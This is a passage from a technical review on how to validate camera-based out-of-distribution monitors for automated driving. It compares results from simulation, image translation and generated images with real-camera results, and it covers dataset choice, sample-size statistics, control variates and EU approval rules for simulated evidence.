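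The monitor also raised alarms about images that the detector could still handle fairly well, which the lead time does not reflect. Aher increased each filter's strength step by step and noted when the alarm sounded and when the detector's average precision had dropped by more than 20%. The alarm sounded for all twelve problems, but the detector's precision dropped that far for only seven. The other five included glare and sensor noise. The reported DAWN results cover only bad weather, so they do not include a false-alarm rate for real images in clear weather.

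## Comparisons between simulated and physical driving

Tests on single images cannot reveal flicker between frames, and they score an alarm on the last frame before a crash the same as one five seconds earlier. They also leave out feedback. A car's steering partly determines what its camera records next, so a small steering error moves the car and changes the view, which leads to the next error.

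### Offline and closed-loop tests

In an offline test, also called model-level testing, a network processes a fixed set of images and testers compare each output with a label. For a steering network *f*, images *xᵢ* and correct steering values *yᵢ*, the usual measure is the mean absolute error:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|y_i - f(x_i)\right|$$

The network fails the test if this error reaches a chosen limit.

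In a closed-loop (system-level) test, the network steers a simulated or physical car, and the camera records the view from each new position. These images usually have no steering labels, because no human drove that exact path. The test fails if the car breaks a safety requirement, for example by leaving its lane.

Suppose a network keeps the car pointing one degree off the direction of the road at 50 kilometres per hour. The car drifts sideways by 24 centimetres per second and is almost a metre off course after four seconds. In an offline test, the images were recorded while a driver stayed in the lane, so an error of one degree in every frame may be acceptable. In a closed-loop test, the images show the lane from an increasingly unusual position. The network may correct its error, or make a larger one because its training images included few such views.

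### A small car and its digital twin

In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) compared a one-sixteenth-scale physical car with its digital twin, a simulation of the car, its camera and its track. They imported a photograph of the indoor track into the simulator and gave the virtual camera the same height, field of view and frame rate as the real one. Three steering networks, DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch, each drove 50 laps both on the physical track and in the simulator.

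The study measured the steering values, the car's distance from the centre of the road, and the network's uncertainty. The software ran the network several times on the same image, each time with randomly chosen parts of the network switched off, and used the variance of the resulting steering values as the uncertainty. This method is called Monte Carlo dropout.

The physical car could not measure its own position, so another network estimated it from the camera images. The researchers trained this network on simulator frames that CycleGAN had made to look like photographs, using exact positions from the simulator as labels. Its average error on real frames was 2.3 centimetres, about 4% of the road's width.

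The distributions of steering values were statistically indistinguishable in simulation and on the physical car, but the cars' paths and the networks' uncertainty differed. The physical car turned more sharply and corrected its course more often. Uncertainty was higher on the physical car for all three networks, though the difference was negligible for DAVE-2, small for Chauffeur and large for Epoch.

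Stocco and colleagues suggest that changing light and camera noise raised the uncertainty. However, they trained separate copies of each network for simulation and for the physical car, so differences between the copies may account for part of the gap. The software also ran the network 64 times per image in simulation but 16 times on the physical car. Using fewer runs makes individual variance estimates fluctuate about twice as much, which produces more extreme scores but does not raise the average variance.

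The researchers then used 19 filters at five strengths to disturb the camera images during driving. The table shows the total number of laps the three networks completed without leaving the road.

| Disturbance | Laps in each world | Clean laps, simulated | Clean laps, physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 60 | 15 | 17 |
| Blur | 75 | 21 | 13 |
| Weather | 60 | 4 | 7 |
| Brightness, contrast and colour | 45 | 18 | 7 |
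| Compression and other loss of detail | 45 | 30 | 35 |
| All | 285 | 88 | 79 |

The totals are similar only because opposite differences partly cancel out. Simulated results were better than physical ones for blur and lighting, and slightly worse for the other disturbances.

Stocco and colleagues also scored how badly each lap failed, based on whether the car returned to the road and how early it left. The score was the same in simulation and on the physical car for 58% of the 285 combinations of network, filter and strength. It was worse on the physical car for 27% and worse in simulation for 15%. In another 36 tests, which added a pattern designed to mislead the network, the scores matched in 20 and were worse in simulation in 16.

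The same filters produced the disturbances in both simulated and physical driving. The study therefore tests whether a simulated car and road can replace physical ones, but not whether filtered fog can replace real fog.

### Uncertainty and a fixed alarm threshold

A monitor can use this uncertainty as its score. If engineers set the alarm threshold in simulation and the scores are higher on the physical car, the monitor will raise more false alarms there.

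The following example assumes that scores in normal driving follow a bell curve. By convention, a shift of 0.2 standard deviations counts as small and one of 0.8 as large.

| Shift on the physical car | False alarms if the threshold gives 5% in simulation | False alarms if the threshold gives 0.1% in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| none | 5% | 0.1% |
| small | 7.4% | 0.19% |
| large | 19.9% | 1.1% |

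The stricter threshold has the larger relative increase in false alarms, with eleven times as many after a large shift. At the small car's 21 frames per second, the monitor would go from one false alarm every 48 seconds to one about every four seconds. Real uncertainty scores are not exactly bell-shaped, so the numbers would differ in practice.

The uncertainty scores from simulation were more useful for ranking laps than as absolute values. Stocco and colleagues took 86 disturbed laps that had gone well in simulation and divided them at the median simulated uncertainty. On the physical car, 21 of the 42 laps above the median failed, compared with 4 of the 44 below it. Simulated uncertainty can therefore help a team decide which physical tests to run first, even if it cannot supply the alarm threshold for the car.

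### Translated images in steering tests

Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2023), in *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems*, repeated a study by Haq and colleagues, who had matched simulated and real sequences by the steering values a network predicted for them. Images matched this way often looked very different. Stocco and colleagues instead recorded 31 sequences (7,906 frames) with the small physical car and used CycleGAN to convert each frame to the simulator's style, so both versions show the same stretch of road and have the same steering label.

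Autumn and Chauffeur are networks trained on real images. With the old matching method, Autumn's errors differed strongly between simulated and physical driving in 30 of 31 sequences. With translated images, the difference was not statistically significant in 17 sequences for Autumn and 24 for Chauffeur.

The average differences can make the match look better than it is. For a copy of Autumn trained in simulation, the average difference was only 0.01 on a steering scale from −1 to 1. But the difference reached at least 0.1 in about a third of the sequences, so positive and negative differences must have cancelled out.

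The translation also went from real images to simulated ones, the opposite of what testers usually need. The result suggests that changing an image's style often has little effect on steering errors when the road layout is real, but it does not establish that a network behaves the same way in a scene built by a simulator.

Haq and colleagues had also found that offline tests missed many closed-loop failures. Stocco and colleagues attribute this largely to averaging the steering error over a whole drive, because the many frames with small errors offset the few with large ones. When they averaged this way in simulation, the offline test missed 11 of Autumn's 18 failures and 9 of Chauffeur's. When they used only the 63 frames before the car left the road, and took labels from the most similar training images, it missed two of Autumn's failures and none of Chauffeur's.

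On the physical car, this method also missed two failures for Autumn and none for Chauffeur, but it wrongly predicted failure in four of 18 normal scenarios for Autumn and five of 18 for Chauffeur. In some of these, the network had just steered differently from the human driver. Testers can also identify the last three seconds only after a failure has happened, while a monitor has to decide during the drive.

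### Test accuracy and faults after translation

In *Bridging the Gap between Real-world and Synthetic Images*, Amini and Nejati (2024) translated simulator images into the style of a network's training images. They compared their own translator, SAEVAE, with CycleGAN and with neural style transfer, which applies the texture of one example image to another. SAEVAE uses two autoencoders. The first learns to rebuild the training images, and the second learns to redraw simulator frames so that the first can rebuild them well.

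The table combines the steering errors of four lane-keeping networks and gives YOLOv5's average precision for detecting cars, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Test images | Steering error | Car detection |
|---|---|---|
| From the same source as the training images | 0.245 | 0.0143 |
| Simulator, untranslated | 0.522 | 0.0065 |
| Translated by SAEVAE | 0.364 | 0.0079 |
| Translated by CycleGAN | 0.469 | 0.0038 |
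| Translated by style transfer | 0.522 | 0.0054 |

SAEVAE closed 57% of the gap in steering error, and CycleGAN closed 19%. However, the training images for steering came from another simulator, so these results measure the gap between two simulators. The car detection test used real KITTI photographs, but the detector hardly worked even on those, so the differences between translators mean little.

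In closed-loop tests on 100 random roads, SAEVAE reduced the average number of lane departures for every network, for example from 2.47 to 1.47 for Chauffeur. Amini and Nejati attribute the removed failures to the simulator's appearance. This is plausible, but no physical car drove these roads, so SAEVAE could also have removed failures that would occur in reality.

To estimate how many faults each test set could reveal, Amini and Nejati clustered the networks' internal values and counted the clusters. For Autumn, the count rose from 2 to 83 with SAEVAE and to 98 with CycleGAN, but stayed at 2 with style transfer. They conclude that translation does not reduce the number of faults a test reveals. But the clusters are not confirmed faults, and the translator may have created some of them by changing the internal values.

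Another of their measures, which works much like an activation monitor, counts an image as surprising if the network's internal values are unusually far from those for the training images. For DAVE-2, CycleGAN lowered the share of surprising images by 96 percentage points, from nearly all to almost none. SAEVAE left the share for DAVE-2 unchanged, although it reduced steering errors more than CycleGAN overall. For Autumn and Chauffeur, no translator changed the share by more than 3 points. The scenes were the same throughout, so the choice of translator can determine whether such a monitor raises an alarm.

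### Task, translator or measure

The studies found that translation can make a network's steering errors more like those on its training images, but they differ on how well CycleGAN does this, even though the task is the same. Much of the difference probably comes from the scenes. Stocco and colleagues compared two versions of the same frame, while Amini and Nejati used different roads from two simulators, and a translator is meant to change only the roads' appearance.

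CycleGAN increased the gap for car detection in Amini and Nejati's study, but Lambertenghi and Stocco's most fully trained CycleGAN closed it. The two studies used different detectors and trained their translators separately, so the task alone cannot explain why their results differ.

The choice of measure matters most for monitors. In the 2021 study, steering values matched between simulated and physical driving, but uncertainty did not. Lambertenghi and Stocco's CycleGAN similarly matched prediction errors but not confidence.

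Driving software can perform better or worse in simulation than in reality, depending on its design. In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco compared simulated, mixed and real driving. A network that computed the controls directly from images performed worse in simulation than in reality, while a modular system with separate perception and planning performed better. When the researchers gave the modular system's planner the true positions of obstacles, the system succeeded in every real and simulated run, so its failures in real driving came from perception. A monitor tested in the simulation would have had few of these perception errors to catch.

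Mixed reality, in which a physical car receives a combination of real and simulated sensor data, came closest to real driving. Results also vary between simulators. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025), Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco found that cars often switched to the left lane after a sharp curve in BeamNG but not in two other simulators. They suggest that rendering differences may be the cause.

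### Diffusion models inside a simulator

*Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* (Baresi, Hu and colleagues, 2024) puts generated images into a closed loop. The paper, presented at the software engineering conference ICSE in 2025, covers 52 conditions, including dust storms, night, forests and various cities, and provides more than a million pairs of original and edited images from the Udacity driving simulator.

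The researchers compared three editing methods. Instruction editing changes the whole image according to a text command. Inpainting keeps the road and redraws everything else. The third method follows inpainting with a refinement step that blends the old and new parts while preserving the main edges.

A diffusion model edits each frame separately, so consecutive frames can look very different, and each edit took between 0.9 and 2.2 seconds. The researchers therefore trained a CycleGAN on 2,000 image pairs for each condition and editing method they tested. It imitates the diffusion model's edits more consistently and takes 12 milliseconds per frame. The simulator still calculates the car's motion, so snow added to the images, for example, would not make the road slippery.

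A segmentation network marked the road in the original and edited images, and the software rejected an edit as invalid if the two areas matched by less than 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. It rejected about 48% of instruction edits, 12% of refined images and less than 1% of plain inpainted ones. People then judged 108 image pairs and reached a clear verdict on 87. The software had accepted 51 of these 87 pairs, and people considered three of the 51 (about 6%) invalid. It had also rejected 16 pairs that people considered valid.

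For the driving tests, Baresi and colleagues selected nine conditions and ran four steering networks with each editing method, for a total of 108 runs. The cars left the road or hit something 600 times, compared with 31 times in the simulator's own conditions. The simulator has far fewer conditions, so part of this difference may come from the number of runs.

Instruction editing caused 411 of the 600 failures, and people rated its images as the least realistic. The researchers acknowledge that unrealistic images may have misled the networks. They also measured how well an autoencoder trained on the networks' training images could rebuild the edited ones. For dust storm, forest and night, the average error was 0.218 with instruction editing and 0.078 with inpainting. An autoencoder monitor could therefore score instruction-edited images almost three times as high as inpainted images with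 the same condition label.

The researchers also tested InterFuser, a driving system that combines cameras and LiDAR, in CARLA. The edited images led to 25 red-light violations and three collisions with vehicles, none of which occurred with the original images. The study used no physical car, so it does not show how many of these failures would happen on a road. However, retraining the steering networks with the edited images reduced failures in the Udacity simulator's own conditions by 35% on average.

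### What averaging 50 frames adds and costs

A monitor that receives video can average its score over several frames. In *Online Out-of-Domain Detection for Automated Driving*, Sämann and Gross (2023) tested this on Synthia, a collection of rendered driving sequences. They added a decoder to a segmentation network and trained it to rebuild the input image from the network's internal values. The training images all showed dawn, and the monitor had to flag other seasons, weather and times of day as unfamiliar.

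The quality of the rebuilt images overlapped between dawn and the other conditions for single frames, but averaging over 50 frames separated them perfectly. But the 1,775 dawn test images make up only 35 separate groups of 50. Even if these groups were independent, zero errors in 35 would be compatible with an actual false-alarm rate of up to about 8%. The image-quality score alone also could not predict the segmentation network's accuracy.

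Averaging works because random variation between frames cancels out while a constant difference remains. If the variation has standard deviation *σ* and is independent from frame to frame, a constant difference *g* between two groups of videos gives, after averaging over *n* frames,

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\frac{g}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{n}{2}}\right)$$

The same formula applies whether *g* comes from a hazard or from the generator. Suppose a generator raises every score by 0.3 standard deviations and the videos show no hazard. The AUROC is only 0.58 for single frames but 0.93 for averages over 50 frames. Neighbouring frames resemble each other, which reduces the effect of averaging. With a correlation of 0.2 between all frames in a group of 50, the AUROC would be 0.68.

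Sämann and Gross used rendered images for both groups, so their result cannot come from a difference between real and rendered images. A test that compares real normal videos with generated hazardous ones could produce a similar result because of that difference, so testers should run the four-cell control on the averaged scores as well as on single frames.

Averaging also delays the alarm. At 10 frames per second, 50 frames take 5 seconds, during which a car travels 69 metres at 50 kilometres per hour and 181 metres at 130. A strong hazard can push the average over the threshold sooner, but a weak one may need the full 5 seconds. Synthia has 5 frames per second, so the delay was 10 seconds.

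This delay is long compared with the warning time monitors can offer. In the lecture slides *Testing and Evaluation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Stocco (2026) reports that the autoencoder monitor SelfOracle correctly predicted 76% of failures 6 to 9 seconds ahead. Adding five seconds of averaging to such a monitor could leave as little as one second to react.

### Tests on full-size vehicles

Recent work on predicting failures still relies heavily on simulation. In *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Naziri, Stocco and colleagues (2025) compared their predictor, Foresee, with SelfOracle for finding near misses worth testing further. Testing guided by Foresee found 38% more failures, but all the tests used CARLA. Foresee also uses the recorded positions and speeds of all nearby road users, which a camera monitor on a real car would have to estimate.

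Stocco's slides describe driving tests in which researchers altered the sensor data of a full-size Volkswagen Passat as it drove. The recorded failures include collisions, road departures, and steering too much or too little. The slides give no results for a failure predictor on this car. The Wisconsin trials used a full-size van but tested braking decisions, not a safety monitor's alarms. No published test from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare a monitor's alarms in simulation with its alarms on a full-size car.

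## What validation on real camera data requires

To compare real and generated images, a team would run the monitor on images from the car's own camera, both in real hazards and in ordinary traffic, and on generated copies of some of those scenes. The team would use the real images to measure error rates and set the alarm threshold, then check how closely the results on the copies match those on the real images.

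### A study design

The team first writes down the claim it wants to support. For a monitor that should raise an alarm when fog is dense, the lens is dirty or an unknown object lies on the road, the claim might be that on public roads in one region, at up to 80 kilometres per hour, the monitor misses at most 10% of hazards and raises at most one false alarm in ten hours. Each hazard also needs a definite limit, such as visibility below 100 metres for dense fog.

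The camera should be the production model, mounted behind the production windscreen and running its final software. It helps to save both the sensor's raw readings and the finished images without compression. If a software update later changes the noise reduction, the team can reprocess the old readings instead of repeating the drives.

For normal driving, the team picks random dates, times and routes within the region. It should also record harmless objects that might cause false alarms. Regulation 2022/1426, the EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles (available on EUR-Lex), includes a test in which the car must not brake hard for something it can safely drive over, such as a manhole lid or a small branch. The regulation also lists objects the car should stop for, including a dustbin, a fallen bicycle and a fallen traffic sign. The team can place all of these objects on a closed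 track.

Fog is hard to arrange, so the team has to wait for it. They should use readings from a weather station or a visibility sensor to decide which drives count as foggy. If they instead search their archive for frames that set off the monitor, they will never find the foggy frames it missed.

Every test frame needs two labels, one for the hazard and one for whether the perception network made an error that matters for safety. The people who assign the labels should not see the monitor's score. In dense fog, they may be unable to see a pedestrian in the image, so the correct answer has to come from another source, such as LiDAR, a dummy at a surveyed position or a clear-weather image of the same place.

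The team splits the recordings by drive into a development set and a final test set. It chooses the alarm threshold on the development set, records the threshold and the rules for excluding frames in a dated plan, and only then runs the monitor on the test set. Choosing the threshold that works best on the test set would make the monitor look better than it is.

Finally, the team picks some of the test scenes at random and generates a counterpart for each. For fog, it takes a clear image of a place it has also filmed in fog and adds fog of the measured density. For objects, it films the road with and without the dustbin, then paints a dustbin into the empty scene at the same spot. The team must also generate normal scenes, as in the four-cell control, and resize and compress all generated images in the same way as the real ones.

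### Measuring fog, dirt and light together

A label such as "fog" is enough to count misses, but it does not reveal how dense the fog has to be before the monitor reacts. Aher, whose camera-health monitor had no such measurements on real images, calls for recordings that measure visibility, lens dirt, light and perception performance jointly and continuously. These are some ways to do it:

| Quantity | Measurement |
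|---|---|
| Visibility | a fog sensor on the car, checked against black-and-white boards at known distances |
| Lens dirt | photographs of an evenly lit white panel before and after each drive |
| Light | a light meter behind the windscreen, plus the camera's exposure settings |
| Perception performance | the network's output compared with LiDAR and with dummies at known positions |

The boards work because fog multiplies the contrast between black and white by the factor *t* = e^(−*βd*) from the fog formula, and visibility is about 3/*β*. If the contrast of a board 50 metres away falls to 22% of its clear-weather value, *β* is 0.03 per metre and visibility is about 100 metres. The team must calculate the contrast from amounts of light, not from stored pixel values.

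For lens dirt, a second camera of the same model right next to the first is especially useful. The team can dirty one lens and keep the other clean while both cameras record the same traffic at the same time. This produces pairs of real images that are nearly identical except for the dirt.

All instruments need a common clock because the conditions often occur together. Fog is common at dawn, when light is low, and it leaves droplets on the glass. A monitor that seems to detect fog may be reacting to the dim light. With separate measurements of fog and light, the team can compare foggy and clear drives at the same light level.

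Measuring the error rate for every combination of conditions takes a lot of data. Three levels of visibility, two of light and two of lens dirt make 12 combinations, so dividing 384 hazards evenly gives 32 per combination. At a detection rate near 90%, the margin of error for each combination is about 10 percentage points. A team should therefore decide beforehand which combinations need their own error rate.

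### What existing datasets can validate

Public datasets of real images can replace part of this work. Besides the datasets used in earlier comparisons, two others are relevant to bad weather. Seeing Through Fog combines road recordings with images from a fog chamber. MUSES contains recordings of each scene from a camera, a LiDAR, a radar and an event camera, which registers changes in brightness. LostAndFound contains sequences in which a car approaches objects that researchers placed on the road.

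| Dataset | Size | Hazard | Camera | Labels | Staged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC, 2021 | 4,006 images | fog, night, rain, snow | one action camera, 1920×1080 | class of each pixel; areas too unclear to label | no |
| DAWN, 2020 | 1,000 images | fog, rain, snow, sandstorms | many, mostly unknown | boxes around road users | no |
| IDD, 2019 | about 10,000 images from 182 drives | unfamiliar roads and traffic | front camera, mostly 1920×1080 | class of each pixel | no |
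| LostAndFound, 2016 | 2,104 labelled frames from 112 sequences | small objects on the road | stereo camera, 2048×1024 | pixels of objects and free road | yes |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, anomalies, 2021 | 100 test images | unusual objects anywhere in the scene | many, from the web | pixels of objects | no |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, obstacles, 2021 | 327 test images | objects on the road | researchers' own recordings | pixels of objects | yes |
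| Seeing Through Fog, 2020 | 12,000 road samples and 1,500 from a chamber | fog, rain, snow | stereo camera with LiDAR and radar | boxes around road users | only in the chamber |
| MUSES, 2024 | 2,500 scenes | fog, rain, snow, night | 1920×1080, with LiDAR and radar | class of each pixel, with unclear areas marked | no |

ACDC is the best starting point for a weather monitor because each hazardous image is paired with one of the same place in normal conditions. A team can run its perception network on these images and compare the output with the dataset's labels. This provides both kinds of label the study needs. But ACDC has no measured visibility for each image, so the team cannot use it to determine the fog density at which the alarm should sound.

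DAWN can test whether a monitor recognises bad weather in images from many cameras. It has no matching normal images, so a false-alarm rate would have to be measured on images from other cameras.

IDD is suitable for testing whether unfamiliar surroundings raise the score. In these tests, the score is best compared with the network's errors, because an unfamiliar street is not in itself a hazard.

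LostAndFound and the obstacle part of SegmentMeIfYouCan show unknown objects where they matter, on the road ahead. However, researchers chose the objects and placed them in quiet locations, so the images are weak evidence of how a monitor would handle cargo that has just fallen off a truck in heavy traffic. The anomaly part of SegmentMeIfYouCan is more varied but mixes cameras and viewpoints. The organisers also withhold the labels of the test images and return only standard scores, so a team cannot use those images to examine individual misses at its own threshold.

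Fewer real-image datasets cover lens dirt. WoodScape, from the car supplier Valeo, labels dirt in images from fisheye cameras, whose view differs greatly from a front camera's. *Spotting the Unexpected* (2025) adds driving sequences with unknown objects, but labels the objects in LiDAR scans, not in the camera images.

None of these datasets comes from the camera in the car under test. A team can use them to rule out weak monitors and detect a dependence on generated images, but it has to determine the final threshold and false-alarm rate from its own recordings.

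### How many hazards and how many hours

Suppose the monitor catches every one of *n* independent hazards. If its true miss rate were *p*, the chance of this happening would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest miss rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance is 5%:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Missing none of 300 hazards therefore puts an upper bound of about 1% on a monitor's miss rate. But requiring zero misses is risky for the developer, because a good monitor can easily fail. The table gives three plans that each set an upper bound of 1%, and the chance that a monitor with a true miss rate of 0.5% passes each one.

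| Misses allowed | Hazards needed | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% |

Even a monitor twice as good as required would probably fail all three. The team has to choose the plan before the test. If it starts with 299 hazards and collects more only after seeing a miss, the stated confidence no longer applies.

To measure a detection rate instead of proving a limit, the team needs a sample size that gives an acceptable margin of error *e*:

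$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{e^2}$$

Estimating a detection rate near 90% with a margin of 3 percentage points takes about 384 hazards (3.84 × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.0009). Halving the margin takes four times as many.

The team should report false alarms per hour of driving rather than per frame. At 10 frames per second, a car records 36,000 frames an hour, so a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per frame would produce 36 false alarms an hour. The setting common in benchmarks, which accepts 95% of normal images, would produce 1,800. Drivers and fallback systems respond to an alarm as a single event, so the team should count a two-second alarm once, not once for each of its 20 frames.

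The limit of one false alarm in ten hours corresponds to about 0.0003% of frames. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor meets this limit, the team needs 30 hours of normal driving without a false alarm, or about 47 hours with one false alarm. This is feasible because normal driving is easy to record.

### Why frames from one drive count for less

At 50 kilometres per hour and 10 frames per second, a car moves 1.4 metres between frames. Two neighbouring frames show almost the same fog, road and traffic, so a monitor that misses the hazard in one will usually miss it in the next. If *m* frames come from each drive and their results have a correlation *r*, the number of frames is worth only

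$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\,r}$$

independent ones. For example, 30 foggy drives with 100 frames each give 3,000 frames. With a correlation of 0.2, they are worth about 144. If the monitor misses none, the limit on its miss rate is about 2%, whereas a calculation with 3,000 independent frames would give 0.1%.

A monitor that missed nothing in the 2,104 labelled frames of LostAndFound would appear to have a miss rate below 0.14%. Counting sequences instead of frames raises that upper limit to 2.6%. Even the higher limit is calculated as if all 112 sequences were independent, although several show the same street or object.

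A bootstrap takes this into account without an estimate of *r*, provided it resamples drives and not frames:

1. List the test drives, keeping all frames from each drive together.
2. Draw the same number of drives from the list at random, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
3. Calculate the miss rate over all frames in the drives drawn.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

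Suppose ten foggy drives have 100 frames each. The monitor misses no frames in seven of them, and 5, 15 and 80 in the other three, so its miss rate is 10%. A calculation that treats the frames as independent gives a range of 8% to 12%, but resampling by drive gives 0% to about 27%, because 80 of the 100 misses come from one drive. Even this range is unreliable with only ten drives. If several drives took place on the same foggy morning, the team should resample by morning.

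The bootstrap also fails when there are no misses, because every resample then has a miss rate of zero. The team can instead use the 3/*n* rule, with *n* as the number of drives. The resulting limit applies to the share of drives with at least one miss.

### Using generated images to save real ones

Generated images cannot replace the real hazards in these calculations, but they can reduce the number a team needs. The method is called control variates. The team tests the monitor on *n* real hazards and on a generated counterpart of each, and also on *k* further generated hazards. Let *F* be 1 for a miss on a real image and 0 otherwise, and let *G* be the same for a generated image. The estimate of the real miss rate is

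$$\hat{p} = \bar{F} + \beta\,(\bar{G}_{\text{extra}} - \bar{G}_{\text{paired}})$$

The bars stand for averages. If the generated versions of the paired scenes turn out harder than the generated scenes in general, the real ones were probably harder than average too, and the formula corrects for this. Any constant error of the generator cancels out, because it affects both averages of *G* equally. With the best choice of *β*, the variance of the estimate is that of the real images alone, multiplied by

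$$1 - \frac{k}{k+n}\,\rho^2$$

where *ρ* is the correlation between *F* and *G*. For a very large generated set, this approaches 1 − *ρ*², so a correlation of 0.8 leaves 36% of the variance.

In the following invented example, the team has 400 pairs.

| | Missed on generated image | Caught on generated image |
|---|---|---|
| Missed on real image | 33 | 7 |
| Caught on real image | 7 | 353 |

The monitor misses 10% of the hazards in both versions, and *ρ* is 0.81. On 4,000 further generated scenes, it misses 8%. The best *β* is 0.73, which gives an estimate of 10% − 0.73 × 2% ≈ 8.5%. The margin of error shrinks from 2.9 to 1.9 percentage points. Without generated images, the team would have needed about 975 real hazards to get the same margin.

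The next table gives the number of pairs that would achieve the same precision as the 384 real hazards calculated earlier, assuming 4,000 extra generated hazards.

| Correlation across scenes | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 370 |
| 0.5 | 295 |
| 0.8 | 147 |
| 0.95 | 41 |

In practice, 41 pairs would be too few to estimate the correlation, because at a miss rate of 10% they would contain only about four real misses.

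This correlation has to be measured across many scenes for one monitor. The correlations of around 0.85 that Loiseau and colleagues found instead measure how well average scores agree across 40 networks. A monitor could miss 10% of real hazards and 10% of generated ones, but in unrelated scenes. Its two averages would then match exactly, but *ρ* would be about zero and the generated images would not reduce the amount of real data needed.

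Yes-or-no results also limit how high the correlation can be. If the monitor misses 10% of real hazards but only 5% of generated ones, *ρ* cannot exceed 0.69, even if every generated miss is also a real one. If the monitor misses none of the real hazards, the correlation can't be measured. The method therefore can't reduce the number of hazards needed to support a miss rate below 1%, which remains 300.

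*Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested control variates on real driving. The simulator rebuilt recorded drives, so each real drive had a matching simulated one. The average closest distance to another vehicle was estimated from 138 real drives through intersections and 781 additional simulated ones. The simulated drives cut the estimate's variance by 83%, and reaching the same precision with real drives alone would have taken 807. The correlation between real and simulated distances was above 0.9, which is plausible for a faithfully rebuilt scene. Nobody appears to have measured this correlation for a safety monitor's alarms, which depend on fine details of the image.

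The same study found little benefit for a four-legged robot, where the correlation between simulated and real errors was 0.07 and the variance fell by only 0.3%. The researchers then used 50 of the 200 pairs to train a small network to predict the real error from the simulated error and the commanded speed. This raised the correlation to 0.62, but the variance fell by only about 6% because those 50 pairs could no longer be used for the estimate. A team testing a monitor could similarly use pairs from earlier tests to predict real misses from the generated image's score, the visibility and the light.

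A related method, prediction-powered inference, usually sets *β* to 1. It takes the average of the generated results and adds the average difference between real and generated results in the pairs. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) applies the method to robots and calculates confidence intervals that remain valid for small samples, requiring only that outcomes have known limits, such as 0 and 1. However, if real and generated misses are unrelated but equally frequent, fixing *β* at 1 roughly doubles the variance instead of leaving it unchanged.

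Both methods require that the paired scenes and the extra ones come from the same distribution. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), which tests robots that handle objects, therefore draws one large pool of scenes and selects some at random for real trials. For fog, a team could draw 4,400 places in its region, generate fog for all of them, and film 400 of them, chosen at random, in real fog. Adding generated scenes because they look especially dangerous would bias the estimate. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that real test data often over-represents such scenes, and that their method estimates averages, not worst cases.

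### Can a test set ever be large enough?

Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, argue that no image test set can establish that a vision system is safe. Their argument concerns how images get into the set. Let *N* be the number of all images the system could meet, *n* the number tested, and *σ*² the variance of its results, which is at most 1/4 for right-or-wrong answers. Let *c* be the correlation between an image's being in the test set and the system's being right about it. The average squared error of the measured accuracy is then

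$$E[c^2]\;\frac{N-1}{n}\left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right)\sigma^2$$

In a random sample, *c*² averages 1/(*N* − 1), so *N* cancels out and the error shrinks as *n* grows. Most datasets are not random samples, because people choose where and when to record and which images to keep. Suppose a fleet records a billion frames and a team tests a million of them, slightly favoring easy ones, so that *c* = 0.01. The typical error is then up to 16 percentage points, the same as for a random sample of ten frames.

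A team cannot calculate *c* from the test set itself. If the team knows nothing about *c*, the formula allows an error of up to 50 percentage points, however many images the team adds. Goldman and Tsotsos calculate that with *c* = 0.1, a team would need half of all possible images to get within 5 points. That figure is less convincing, because it keeps *c* fixed while *N* grows. For a test set of a million images out of 10²⁰ possible ones, *c* could not exceed about 10⁻⁷. The difficulty therefore comes from not knowing how selection affected the test set, rather than from the number of possible images.

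However, a monitor needs an error rate only for a stated operating domain, not for every image a camera could take. Goldman and Tsotsos themselves allow for random samples in narrow domains, such as all X-rays taken in one hospital in a year. A shuttle operator with three fixed routes can record every trip for a year and pick test drives at random. The result applies to those routes in that year. Extending it to the next year or another city requires assuming that conditions there are similar.

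Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, calculate how likely this assumption is to hold. They first use data from one environment to estimate a range for each probability of misjudging the system's position, and calculate the worst-case chance of a safe run within these ranges. They then collect data in a new environment and calculate the probability that its error rates lie within the same ranges. The result has two parts, for example a 95% chance of a safe run if the ranges still apply, and an 80% probability that they do. So far they have tested this on a simulated waypoint task and on a toy car that has to climb a hill, both far simpler than traffic.

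The reply does not hold for very strict targets. Goldman and Tsotsos cite a limit of 10⁻⁸ failures per driving hour for road vehicles, and a team would need 300 million hours without a failure to demonstrate it. They also cite an industrial scale for safety parts that act only on demand. Its lowest level allows one failure in 10 uses, the second-lowest allows one in 100, and the highest allows one in 10,000. A test of 300 hazards without a miss would support the second-lowest level, while the highest would take 30,000. Carmakers use a different scale, but this one gives an idea of what a feasible test can contribute.

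A stated domain also needs a boundary that the car can detect. If the claim covers visibility down to 50 metres, the car has to detect when visibility drops below that. If the monitor is responsible for this, the test has to include scenes on both sides of the boundary.

### What the rules require of simulated evidence

Regulation 2022/1426 allows simulation in the approval of a fully automated vehicle, but the tests "may not be based solely on computer simulations". The approval authority must carry out or witness a minimum set of tests on a track and on the road. The manufacturer must also show that perception is robust against sensor faults and bad weather. Testers may induce faults and bring the car to the limits of its operating conditions, which allows staged hazards such as a dirty lens.

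Part 4 of the regulation's third annex sets out when simulated results count as credible. The manufacturer has to:

- define what the simulation will be used for and where it stops being valid
- compare it with real data and justify the remaining difference
- estimate the uncertainty of the results and add safety margins to match
- store every version used for approval and trace each result to its settings

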